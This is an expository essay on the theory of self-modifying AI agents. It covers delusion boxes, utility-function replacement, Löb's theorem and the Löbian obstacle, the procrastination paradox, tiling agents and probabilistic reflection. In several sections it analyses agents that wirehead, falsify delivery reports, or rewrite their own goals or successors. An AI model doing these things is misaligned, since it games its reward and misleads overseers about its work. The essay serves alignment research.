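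In the companion paper, Ring and Orseau also let the environment write to the code, and gave the agent a "delusion box" with which it can replace its percepts. An agent that seeks rewards can set the box to report a reward of 1 forever. Let $P$ be its probability that such a box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, so the agent will use the box once

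$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

That is 77% for a planner that delivers on time with probability 0.7. From then on, the only risk to the agent is that something might change its code. In a simplified case where the only alternative program is a simple one that sets the reward to 0, the reward is 1 exactly when the code is intact, so the best policy is the same as that of an agent built only to survive. Of the four kinds of agent, only the one that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from false percepts.

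Ring and Orseau argue for these claims but mostly do not prove them as theorems. Later models embed the agent more fully in its environment. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) let the environment alter the agent's memory and show that in some environments only truly random behaviour is then optimal.

### Three ways to value the future

The theorems come from Everitt and colleagues, who model an agent that picks a new policy or a new utility function along with each action. The two options are nearly equivalent because a change of utility function can bring about any change of policy. Any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as the one that gives 1 whenever the latest action is the one that policy would have chosen.

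Such an agent needs a rule for valuing a future in which its utility function may change, and there are three candidates. In the formulas below, the subscript of $\mathbb{E}$ is the policy the agent expects will choose its later actions, and $u_t$ is its utility function at step $t$.

$$\text{Hedonistic:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_{k+1})\Big]$$

$$\text{Ignorant:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_{k+1})\Big]$$

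$$\text{Realistic:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{t+1},\,\pi_{t+2},\dots}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_{k+1})\Big]$$

The hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant agent judges every step by its present utility function but assumes it will keep following its present policy. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it accounts for how a new policy would change its actions.

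Suppose the route planner finds a bug in its text interface, as a chess program does in an example by Everitt and colleagues. One command, available only today, replaces its utility function with one that gives 1 to everything. The planner handles deliveries today and tomorrow. Each day's deliveries are on time with probability 0.7 if the vans go out, and today's vans have already left. A planner with the new function has no reason to send the vans out tomorrow, so we assume it leaves them parked. We also ignore discounting.

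| Rule | Keep the function | Replace it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Replace |
| Ignorant | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 | 0.7 + 0 = 0.7 | Keep |

Everitt and colleagues prove the general version of each row. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always equals 1 is an optimal policy, because it achieves the highest possible total, $1/(1-\gamma)$. This remains true if the agent foresees how its behaviour will change. A programmer could accidentally build such an agent by writing a planning routine that looks up the utility function afresh on each imagined day.

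An ignorant agent gives the same value to every self-modification, so it may damage itself without any incentive to do so. *Model-based Utility Functions* proves that some optimal policy never modifies itself, but this isn't enough to rule out such damage because, as Everitt and colleagues note, the same statement is true of ignorant agents.

If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, then every policy it later adopts acts just as well by the original utility function. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent is acting optimally and considers a successor that would act worse after some percept. The agent's belief gives every percept a positive probability, so this successor has a strictly lower expected utility than the present policy, and the agent will not choose it. The agent may still adopt a successor that does equally well. For example, if the planner with the new function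 also sent the vans out, the realistic row would be a tie.

The theorem is less about self-improvement than it may appear. An agent that already takes the best possible action cannot find a successor that acts better. The only improvements left are ones such as faster computation, which the model does not count. (Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial, is meant to find improvements of this kind.)

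### Agents that make small mistakes

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak show that whether a nearly perfect agent is nearly safe depends on the kind of mistake it makes. They give the agent one of four limited errors and work out how much expected utility it could lose from day $t$ onwards. The last column of the table uses $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and the most utility an agent can get is then 10.

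| Error | Greatest loss from day $t$ on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choices up to $\varepsilon$ worse than the best | $\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}, \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$ | 0.01 on day 1, 0.24 on day 31, 10 from day 67 |
| Utility function wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ per step | $\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$ | 0.2 |
| Probabilities wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ | $\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$ | 1.65 |
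| Discount factor too low | Fixed by the two discount factors | See below |

Only the first loss grows with time. Suppose a chain of successors would send the vans out for 66 days and then park them forever. On day 1, the planner discounts everything after day 66 so heavily that the discounted loss is only $0.9^{66} \times 10 \approx 0.0096$. This is within its margin of error, so it may accept the plan. Measured from day 67, however, the plan loses all the remaining value.

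A planner that could not modify itself would not have this problem, even with the same margin of error. It would reconsider every morning, and on day 67 it would judge parking the vans to be 10 units worse than sending them out, a thousand times its margin. The self-modifying planner has left that decision to a successor that may be less careful.

The first bound is also an average over what the planner might observe. A successor that fails permanently after a snowstorm, where the storm has a one in a thousand chance of happening, lowers the expected value calculated on day 1 by 0.009. The planner may therefore accept this successor too, and if the snow comes tomorrow, it loses everything at once.

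The other three errors do not accumulate, because the agent still optimises perfectly by its own mistaken standard. It won't adopt a successor that does worse by that standard, so its successors repeat the original mistake without adding to it. The original mistake can still be serious. If the correct discount factor is 0.99 and the agent uses 0.9, it will prefer seven good days followed by permanent failure to seven bad days followed by permanent success. By the correct standard, that choice loses about 86 out of a possible 100.

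These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent will do this badly. Someone who really discounts the future loses at most 0.01 in the example, as judged on day 1. The result matters to designers who care about day 67 as much as day 1 and added the discount only to make the calculation manageable.

If $\varepsilon = 0$, the first bound reduces to the theorem for realistic agents. Tětek and colleagues add that the theorem holds only with probability 1, not in every possible case, but both papers assume that every percept has a positive probability, which seems to remove the distinction.

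### Does a rational agent keep its goals?

Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system has a basic drive to preserve its goals. The theorem supports this for realistic agents, but an agent can be intelligent without being realistic. The hedonistic planner calculates as well as the realistic agent but gives up its goal at the first opportunity.

Even a realistic agent may change its goal if others react to its code. Everitt and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that percepts do not depend on self-modifications. For example, a rival firm might share its loading docks only with a planner whose utility function also counts the rival's parcels. If access to the docks raises the planner's own success rate from 0.7 to 0.9, rewriting its utility function serves its present goal. Such deals are possible in Orseau and Ring's setting, where the environment can read the agent's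 code.

How an agent discounts future rewards can also give it a reason to rewrite itself. Among discounting schemes that don't depend on the date, only exponential discounting, where each day counts for a fixed fraction of the day before, keeps preferences consistent over time. Suppose a planner gives today's rewards full weight and all later rewards half weight, and can earn either 0.6 on Wednesday or 1 on Thursday. On Monday it values these at 0.3 and 0.5, so it prefers to wait. On Wednesday it values them at 0.6 and 0.5, so it will take the smaller reward. On Monday it therefore has a reason to rewrite the planner that will be in charge on Wednesday.

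An agent can also fail at its task without changing its utility function. The theorem does not prevent the planner from falsifying the delivery reports that its utility function takes as input. The delusion box allows this kind of falsification, which researchers call wireheading.

The hardest premise to satisfy is that the agent knows what each modification will do. The planner in the two-day example knew that its successor would leave the vans parked, but a real planner would need a way to find out. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) considers agents that approve a self-modification only after finding a proof about it. The paper warns that if the agent's method of reasoning about its successors is too powerful, the method becomes inconsistent and the agent may approve obviously bad modifications. If the method is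 too weak, the agent cannot approve even obviously good ones.

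## Why can an agent that relies on proof not simply trust its successor?

An agent that changes itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement can approve some rewrites, but not an apparently harmless one in which its successor makes decisions by proof in the same way. Such an agent seems about as safe as a self-improving agent can be. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) works out a design for one in detail. Given such a proof, the Gödel machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites.

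### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with two subprograms. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other is a proof searcher, which works from axioms describing the hardware, the rewards and costs of actions, what the designers know about the environment (including probabilities), the utility function, and the machine's own initial program. A program can contain a description of itself without circularity, since some programs can print their own text.

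The searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof of a "target theorem" about it:

$$u(\text{switch at time } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at time } t_1)$$

Here $u$ is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The theorem includes a time, $t_1$, because the world changes while the machine calculates. Once the proof is complete, a routine checks that enough time remains before $t_1$, waits until $t_1$, and hands control to the replacement. Nothing else in the initial program can start a rewrite.

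The searcher finds proofs by running short programs that write them. Each program $w$ has a prior probability $P(w)$. In phase $i$, the searcher runs every program with $P(w) \ge 2^{-i}$ for up to $2^i P(w)$ steps. A program with probability 1/1024 gets one step in phase 10 and 1,024 steps in phase 20. If it needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the searcher finds it after at most about two million steps. The slowdown is large, but it depends on $P(w)$ and not on how hard the problem is, and the machine may later reduce it by rewriting the searcher.

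Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal". This holds because the right-hand side of the target theorem already includes whatever the searcher would find later. If today's candidate is worth 8 and the present program would find one worth 9 tomorrow, without losing anything by waiting, the target theorem for today's candidate is false and the machine should wait.

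The claim is relative to the utility function, the axioms and the current searcher. If the searcher would never find the program worth 9, the one worth 8 counts as globally optimal. The theorem also assumes only that the axioms are consistent, and consistent axioms can be false. For example, an axiom that the north road is always clear may be consistent, and a route planner that relied on it could prove that it should send every van that way even when the road is jammed.

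The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever improve. The machine must ignore any rewrite whose benefit it cannot prove, and Schmidhuber notes that in some environments it can never prove a target theorem. He argues that this should not worry anyone, because humans could not do much without a proof either. His argument seems to overlook that engineers adopt new programs based on tests, as do recent systems named after the Gödel machine.

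In one of his examples, the machine starts with a slow general method in a world where repeatedly pressing a lever earns the highest reward. A short proof shows that it should stop preparing and start pressing. The proof is easy because the replacement always does the same thing, whereas a successor that makes its own decisions is harder to reason about.

### Löb's theorem

Let $T$ be a proof system, such as the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC), and let $\Box P$ mean "there is a proof of $P$ in $T$". Anyone who trusts $T$ accepts that $\Box P \rightarrow P$, or in words, that if $P$ has a proof then $P$ is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed how rarely $T$ itself can prove this:

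$$\text{If } T \vdash \Box P \rightarrow P, \text{ then } T \vdash P$$

The symbol $\vdash$ means "proves". So $T$ can prove "if $P$ has a proof, then $P$ is true" only when it can prove $P$ anyway.

Löb's argument uses three facts about systems like ZFC. If $T$ proves $A$, then $T$ also proves $\Box A$. $T$ proves that if $A \rightarrow B$ and $A$ both have proofs, so does $B$. And $T$ proves $\Box A \rightarrow \Box\Box A$. The argument also needs a sentence $\psi$ that refers to its own provability, which a standard construction of Gödel's supplies:

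$$T \vdash \psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\psi \rightarrow P)$$

Roughly, $\psi$ means "if this sentence has a proof, then $P$". Now assume that $T$ proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$.

1. $T$ proves $\psi \rightarrow (\Box\psi \rightarrow P)$, by the definition of $\psi$.
2. By the first two facts, $T$ proves $\Box\psi \rightarrow (\Box\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box P)$.
3. By the third fact, $T$ proves $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\Box\psi$, and therefore $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box P$.
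4. Together with the assumption, this gives $\Box\psi \rightarrow P$.
5. But that is equivalent to $\psi$, so $T$ proves $\psi$.
6. Then $T$ also proves $\Box\psi$, and by step 4 it proves $P$.

If $P$ is "0 = 1", the assumption amounts to $T$ proving its own consistency, and the conclusion is that $T$ proves 0 = 1. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

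### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff explained in 2013 what this means for self-modification. Their basic agent acts only after proving that the action will achieve its goal. Fallenstein and Soares give a version that uses expected utility. Their agent has a fallback action (for a route planner, repeating yesterday's routes) and a clever component, called the suggester, that the designers do not fully trust. The suggester proposes an action and a proof in $T$ that the action is at least as good as the fallback. The agent checks the proof and takes the fallback if the proof has any fault.

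The designers can rely on this agent without relying on the suggester. As long as the theorems of $T$ are true, the agent does at least as well as the fallback.

Now the suggester proposes replacing the planner with a new version that has a better suggester but follows the same rule and uses the same $T$. For each action $a$ open to the new version, let $\varphi(a)$ be the statement that $a$ is at least as good as its fallback, and assume that its fallback is at least as good as the old one. The old version tries to prove that the switch is safe:

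1. From the new version's code, it proves that the new version will either take the fallback or take some action $a$ for which $\Box\varphi(a)$ holds.
2. If the new version takes the fallback, then it does as well as the fallback.
3. Otherwise, the old version must get from $\Box\varphi(a)$ to $\varphi(a)$. It doesn't know which action the new version will choose, so it needs $\Box\varphi(a) \rightarrow \varphi(a)$ for every $a$.
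4. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove this for every $a$ only if it also proves $\varphi(a)$ for every $a$.

The last step would require a proof that every action, including leaving the vans parked for ever, is at least as good as the fallback. No sound system proves that, so the old version cannot approve the switch, a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

The agent cannot approve the new version even if nothing is wrong with it. The designers' argument for relying on the old version applies equally to the new one, but it depends on the theorems of $T$ being true, which the agent cannot prove within $T$. For the same reason, the agent could not approve an identical copy of itself. It also could not approve doing nothing and deciding tomorrow, because Fallenstein and Soares treat keeping the present code as a choice of successor.

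Their agent can account for uncertainty about the world by assigning probabilities to what the successor might observe and to interference with the successor's code, then averaging over these cases. But it still needs step 3 in each case where the successor acts on a proof.

The Gödel machine seems to face the same difficulty. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of making part of the proof searcher twice as fast. But finding proofs sooner is useful only if the rewrites they justify are real improvements, and showing this in general again requires inferring that a statement is true because it is provable.

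Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed, so a limit on computing power does not by itself remove the problem.

### Checking each action in advance

Step 3 fails only because the old version has no particular proof to look at. If the successor gave it a proof of $\varphi(a)$, the old version could check the proof line by line and conclude $\varphi(a)$ without trusting $T$ in general. The old version might therefore try to work out beforehand what the successor would do in every situation, and check each action separately.

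For a planner with 40 parcels a day, each either late or on time, there are $2^{40}$ possible reports for a single day, or about a trillion. At one second per report, checking the successor's response to all of them would take about 35,000 years.

A faster computer would not solve the problem because of the Vingean principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. If the old planner can work out the new planner's routes, it is already as clever as the new one and doesn't need a replacement. It therefore has to reason from something general, such as the rule the successor uses to choose, which brings it back to step 3.

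The old planner could also stay in charge and let the successor only suggest actions, each with a proof. It would then avoid approving actions nobody has seen. But if it has to compare today's options by what they will lead to, it still needs to know that whatever it approves tomorrow will be good, and by Löb's theorem it cannot prove this in general either.

### The procrastination paradox

Adding the missing trust as an axiom makes $T$ inconsistent. Logicians can construct a $T$ that includes $\Box P \rightarrow P$ for every statement $P$, where $\Box$ means provable in the enlarged system, but by Löb's theorem this system proves every statement, including 0 = 1.

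Fallenstein and Soares use an example about pressing a button to show that too much trust is dangerous even apart from the formal contradiction. In the planner's terms, one parcel must be delivered, but any day will do. The planner can deliver it today or leave it for tomorrow, when it will face the same choice. It reasons that tomorrow's planner will either deliver the parcel or have a proof that waiting is just as good. Either way the parcel will arrive, so it is fine to wait today. The next day the planner reasons the same way, and the same happens every day after that, so the parcel is never delivered.

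In the formal version, delivering is worth 1, waiting is worth whatever the next version's choice is worth, and the agent delivers by default. An agent based on ZFC cannot complete the argument for waiting, so it delivers the parcel. The same weakness that prevents harmless rewrites also prevents endless delay. A repair of the Löbian obstacle has to allow harmless rewrites without also allowing endless delay. Fallenstein and Soares note that two separate attempts have failed because of versions of the paradox, including one based on probabilities instead of proofs.

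### Chains of weaker systems

One repair gives each successor a weaker proof system than its predecessor. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, and let each $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ with an added axiom that whatever $T_n$ proves is true:

$$T_{n+1} = T_n + (\Box_{T_n} P \rightarrow P \text{ for every } P)$$

An agent that uses $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$, because $T_7$ can prove that $\Box_{T_6}\varphi(a)$ implies $\varphi(a)$. Löb's theorem does not apply, since the two systems are different. All of these systems are consistent if ZFC plus a standard assumption about very large infinite sets is consistent.

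But the agent can hand over control only seven times. Starting at a higher level only delays the end. An agent that began with $T_{1{,}000{,}000}$ and dropped one level each second would reach $T_0$ in less than twelve days. Self-improvement should also produce stronger successors, but here each successor can prove less than the agent that built it.

Fallenstein's "parametric polymorphism" keeps the same system throughout. It adds a symbol $\kappa$ for a whole number that nobody specifies, and in simplified form the axiom

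$$\kappa > 0 \rightarrow \big(\Box\varphi(\kappa) \rightarrow \varphi(\kappa - 1)\big)$$

Under this axiom, if the system proves something about $\kappa$, then it is true of $\kappa - 1$. This is weak enough to be safe. If $\kappa$ is 0, the axiom has no effect, and if the whole system is true when $\kappa$ is $n$, then the axiom is true when $\kappa$ is $n + 1$. By induction, the system is true whatever number $\kappa$ stands for.

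Suppose the planner must prove that no parcel will be lost in the next $\kappa$ days. Tomorrow, its successor will need the same kind of proof for the $\kappa$ days starting then. From the successor's proof, today's planner can infer that no parcel will be lost in the $\kappa - 1$ days from tomorrow. It checks today's deliveries directly, which completes the $\kappa$ days it had to cover. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, and this can continue indefinitely.

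The drawback is that the system cannot prove even that $\kappa > 0$, since $\kappa$ might stand for 0. The designers can see that the planner's result holds for every number of days, but the planner cannot prove this. According to a discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, such an agent can always tile but never discovers anything about $\kappa$. If its successor proves that the parcel with no deadline will be delivered, the planner can conclude only that it will be delivered if $\kappa > 0$, which is not enough to justify waiting.

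### How much trust an endless chain allows

A chain of different systems could also go upwards, with $T_1$ proving that the theorems of $T_2$ are true, $T_2$ doing the same for $T_3$, and so on without end. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about such chains. If the systems extend ordinary arithmetic and each proves the next one completely sound, then they can all be true only of "nonstandard" numbers, which include extra numbers larger than every ordinary number (0, 1, 2 and so on). A proof in one of these systems that the parcel will arrive on some day could therefore refer to a day that never comes.

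Limiting what each system proves about the next avoids this problem. Fallenstein and Soares cite a result that there is an endless sequence of sound systems in which each $T_n$ proves that $T_{n+1}$ is right about statements of one form, namely that something holds at every time $\ell$, where a computer can check any given $\ell$. "No parcel is lost up to day $\ell$, for every $\ell$" has this form, and if it is false, checking a particular day would show that. "The parcel will arrive eventually" does not have this form, because checking a single day could never refute it.

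With discounting, Fallenstein and Soares can express a comparison of expected utilities as a claim that a finite check can refute if it is false. Suppose the fallback is worth 7 in total, each day is worth at most 1, and each day counts 0.9 times as much as the day before, so no policy can be worth more than 10. After three days of earning nothing, a successor could still reach 7.29 if it earned the maximum every day after that. After four such days it could reach only 6.56, so the claim that it is at least as good as the fallback fails a finite check. A true claim passes every such check. An agent can therefore approve an endless series of rewrites if its environment is computable and it discounts the future, though it must move to a different proof system each time.

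### Payor's chocolate problem

In *Working through a small tiling result*, James Payor (2025) changes what the agent has to prove. In his problem, adapted from a forum user called cousin_it, a program is asked whether it wants some chocolate and whether it accepts program $Y$ as its successor. The program should accept the chocolate and a wide range of successors, but every chain of successors must keep accepting chocolate.

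He first calls a program good if every finite chain of accepted successors that starts with it accepts the chocolate throughout. The first bot, $B$, takes the chocolate and accepts $Y$ exactly when $\Box\,\text{good}(Y)$. To accept itself as a successor, it would need a proof that it is good, which comes to

$$\Box\big(\forall Y:\ \Box\,\text{good}(Y) \rightarrow \text{good}(Y)\big)$$

Let $Y$ be a bot that refuses chocolate. Then good($Y$) is plainly false, and the formula requires $T$ to prove that good($Y$) has no proof in $T$. By Löb's theorem, $T$ would then prove good($Y$). If $T$ is sound, it cannot prove a false statement, so $B$ rejects its own copy.

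The change is to count a program as good if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good in the same sense:

$$\text{good}'(X) \leftrightarrow X \text{ takes chocolate} \wedge \forall Y:\ \big(X \text{ accepts } Y \rightarrow \Box\,\text{good}'(Y)\big)$$

The new bot, $B'$, takes the chocolate and accepts $Y$ exactly when $\Box\,\text{good}'(Y)$. To accept itself, it now needs a proof of

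$$\forall Y:\ \Box\,\text{good}'(Y) \rightarrow \Box\,\text{good}'(Y)$$

This is trivially true, so $B'$ accepts its own copy. $B'$ only has to prove that its successors will have proofs, not that those proofs are correct. It also accepts $B$ and every successor that $B$ accepted.

The definition of good′ can mention good′ itself because it does so only inside $\Box$, which the construction that produces $\psi$ in Löb's proof allows. Löb's theorem also implies that all such definitions are provably equivalent. A commenter on *Working through a small tiling result* had objected that there might be many such definitions and that bots using different ones would distrust each other, but withdrew the objection because of this equivalence.

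The designers still have to trust $T$. If $B'$ accepts $Y$ and $Y$ accepts $Z$, then $T$ proves that $Y$ is good′, and therefore proves that "$Z$ is good′" is provable in $T$. To conclude that $Z$ really takes chocolate, someone has to infer at each link that what $T$ proves is true. The designers can do this if they believe that $T$ is sound, but $B'$ cannot in general.

The new rule is also fragile. Payor gives the example of a bot that accepts a successor after proving that a proof of the successor's goodness exists, without having that proof. $B'$ rejects this bot, although it looks harmless, because accepting it would require $T$ to prove $\Box\Box\,\text{good}'(Y) \rightarrow \Box\,\text{good}'(Y)$. The rule works for $B'$ because its successor happens to search for exactly the right kind of proof. Payor adds that a forum user called Giles proposed the idea 13 years earlier. Payor would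 like a theory in which the correct rule follows from general principles instead of being designed by hand.

It matters that the bots must take chocolate every time they are asked, because the matching definition fails for the parcel with no deadline. That definition would count a planner as good if it delivers today or if its successor is provably good. A planner that always waits and keeps its own code is its own successor, so it is good exactly when it is provably good. By Löb's theorem, $T$ then proves that this planner is good, even though it never delivers the parcel, and the procrastination paradox returns.

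Another commenter suggested accepting successors based on high probability instead of proof. If the first handover had a 1% chance of failing, and the chance halved at each later handover, the total risk over an endless chain would stay below 2%. Payor replied that one would then need a reason to trust the probabilities. According to Demski and colleagues, Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically.

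## Does replacing proof with probability remove the obstacle?

Armstrong was responding to *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), which had appeared a month earlier. In it, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász describe a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, including sentences about those same probabilities. They hoped that it could trust itself in a way that no proof system can. Their work starts from Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth, which is older than Löb's theorem.

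### A language cannot define its own truth

In 1933 Alfred Tarski proved that "arithmetical truth cannot be defined in arithmetic", in the informal wording of Wikipedia's *Undefinability theorem*. The same goes for any richer language, as long as it is consistent. Suppose such a language had a predicate True that worked for all of its own sentences:

$$\mathrm{True}(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) \leftrightarrow \varphi$$

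The corner marks turn a sentence into its name, which is a number that encodes it. The construction that supplied $\psi$ in Löb's proof also supplies a sentence $G$ that amounts to "this sentence is not true":

$$G \leftrightarrow \neg\mathrm{True}(\ulcorner G\urcorner)$$

The first formula then makes $G$ true exactly when it is not true. So an agent cannot state "everything I prove is true" as one sentence of its own language, and by Löb's theorem it cannot prove the claim one sentence at a time either.

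Logicians usually respond with a hierarchy of languages, each defining truth for the one below. Others accept that sentences like $G$ are neither true nor false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) quotes the paper's objection that a language with such sentences has no way to test whether a sentence is undefined, and that many useful statements about the language are undefined along with the paradoxes. Christiano and colleagues instead give these sentences probabilities between 0 and 1.

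### What the reasoner knows about its own probabilities

The construction starts from a theory $T$, such as ZFC, and adds a symbol $P$ to its language. $P(\varphi)$ is the probability that the reasoner assigns to $\varphi$, while $P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)$ is a term inside the language that is meant to represent that number. Nothing yet requires the two to agree. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* describes a reasoner that assigns probability 1 to $\varphi$ and probability 0 to "$P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) = 1$".

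The probabilities must be coherent, which means they come from giving weights that add up to 1 to the mathematical worlds in which the axioms of $T$ hold. $P(\varphi)$ is the total weight of the worlds where $\varphi$ is true, so theorems get probability 1 and contradictions get 0. $P$ can also be used to pick a world at random. One goes through all sentences in some order and accepts each one or its negation, with the probability that $P$ gives it given the earlier choices. The accepted sentences completely describe one world, and they include $\varphi$ with probability $P(\varphi)$.

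The natural next demand is exact self-knowledge. Uchii, in *Higher Order Probabilities and Coherence* (published online in 2022), takes it as an axiom that $P(h) = p$ if and only if $P(P(h) = p) = 1$. This breaks down once a sentence can refer to its own probability. Let $G$ now be the sentence "my probability is below one half":

$$G \leftrightarrow P(\ulcorner G\urcorner) < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

No value of $P(G)$ is consistent. If $P(G)$ is below 1/2, the reasoner is certain of that, so it is certain of $G$ and $P(G)$ must be 1. If $P(G)$ is 1/2 or more, the reasoner is certain of that too, so it is certain that $G$ is false and $P(G)$ must be 0.

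Christiano and colleagues therefore ask for slightly less. Their reflection principle covers every sentence $\varphi$ of the extended language and all rational numbers $a$ and $b$:

$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\Rightarrow\; P\big(a < P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) < b\big) = 1$$

The first two cases still fail, but 1/2 is now a possible answer. Any open interval that contains 1/2 also contains numbers on both sides of it. The reasoner is therefore certain that its probability for $G$ lies between 0.49 and 0.51, or between 0.4999 and 0.5001, but it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 1/2. It gives probability 1/2 to the value being very slightly below 1/2. If the threshold in $G$ were 30%, the answer would be 30%, and the reasoner would give a 30% chance to the value being slightly lower.

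"Slightly" here means by less than any ordinary fraction. A world in which $P(\ulcorner G\urcorner)$ is below 1/2 but above 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on must contain a whole number larger than all the ordinary ones, since only the reciprocal of such a number is small enough to fit in the gap. These are the nonstandard numbers that caused trouble for endless chains of proof systems, and this reasoner gives at least half its probability to worlds that contain them.

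The arrow in the principle has to go one way only. If it went both ways, the sentence $K \leftrightarrow P(\ulcorner K\urcorner) < 1$ would have a probability below 1 exactly when its probability was 1. A weaker converse does follow from the principle:

$$P\big(a \le P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) \le b\big) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; a \le P(\varphi) \le b$$

In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), one of the paper's authors says that losing exact statements is like programming, where he never relies on exact comparisons between decimal numbers.

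### Why such an assignment exists

The existence proof must show that some coherent assignment agrees with its own description. For any coherent assignment $P'$, the true statements of the form $a < P'(\varphi) < b$ can be read as axioms about the symbol $P$. Let $f(P')$ be the set of all coherent assignments that give each of these axioms probability 1. An assignment $P$ satisfies the reflection principle if it belongs to its own set, $P \in f(P)$.

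For $G$ alone, one can write the whole function down:

| Value of $P'(G)$ | $P(G)$ with exact self-knowledge | $P(G)$ with the reflection principle |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly 1/2 | 0 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Above 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The value in the middle column jumps from 1 to 0 without ever matching the first column, whereas the value in the last column matches it at 1/2. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees a match for all sentences at once, provided that the coherent assignments form a compact, convex set, each $f(P')$ is convex and non-empty, and $f$ has a closed graph. A closed graph means that if a sequence of pairs, each consisting of an assignment $P'$ and a member of $f(P')$, approaches a limit, the limit is also such a pair. Exact self-knowledge violates the closed-graph condition at 1/2.

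The theorem does not determine a unique probability assignment. For example, the reflection principle allows a sentence that amounts to "my probability is above one half" to have probability 0, 1/2 or 1.

The paper concludes that Tarski's theorem holds, in a sense, only because complete certainty requires infinite precision. This seems a fair diagnosis of the liar sentence. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* objected that the proof does not show how to define $P$ within the language, so it may use a second language without this being noticed. The objection has some force, because the language gains only a symbol for the probabilities, while their values come from an argument made outside the language.

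### Löb's proof with a margin of error

If a reasoner can describe its own probabilities, a version of Löb's theorem might hold with "has high probability" in place of "has a proof". In that version, a system that proves "if $Q$ has probability at least 0.8, then $Q$" would also prove $Q$. Armstrong tried to adapt Löb's argument to probabilities and found the step where it fails.

The argument needs a sentence $L$ that refers to its own probability:

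$$L \leftrightarrow \big(P(\ulcorner L\urcorner) \ge 0.9 \rightarrow Q\big)$$

1. Suppose that $L$ has probability at least 0.901.
2. Then the system is almost certain that $L$ has probability at least 0.9.
3. Given $L$, this implies $Q$, so $Q$ has a probability of roughly 0.9 or more.
4. That is above 0.8, so by assumption $Q$ is true.

The system has now proved that if $L$ has probability at least 0.901, then $Q$. In Löb's original proof, the matching statement is equivalent to the self-referential sentence, so the system proves that sentence and then $Q$. Here $L$ requires $Q$ to follow from $L$ having probability at least 0.9, but the system has shown this only for 0.901. The difference comes from step 2, which replaces Löb's $\Box A \rightarrow \Box\Box A$. A reasoner that knows its probabilities only approximately needs a margin in that step, which can be arbitrarily small but not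 zero.

A different proof might still have worked, so Armstrong also gave a counterexample to the theorem. A coherent reasoner gives "0 = 1" probability 0, and by the reflection principle it is certain that this probability is below one half. It is therefore also certain that if "0 = 1" has probability at least one half, then 0 = 1, because a false premise implies anything. If the probabilistic Löb theorem were true, the reasoner would accept 0 = 1, which it does not, so the theorem is false.

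Armstrong took this to mean that identical probabilistic systems can trust each other to within any small margin, provided someone can actually compute $P$. But avoiding Löb's theorem is not enough to establish that trust, and the reflection principle justifies less of it than one might expect.

### A true principle the reasoner cannot believe

The reflection principle describes the reasoner from outside. To justify a long series of successors, the reasoner would probably have to believe the principle in general. The *Walkthrough* notes that a contradiction follows if the reasoner gives the general principle probability 1. A later result, *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle*, rules out any probability above 0 for coherence and the inner principle together.

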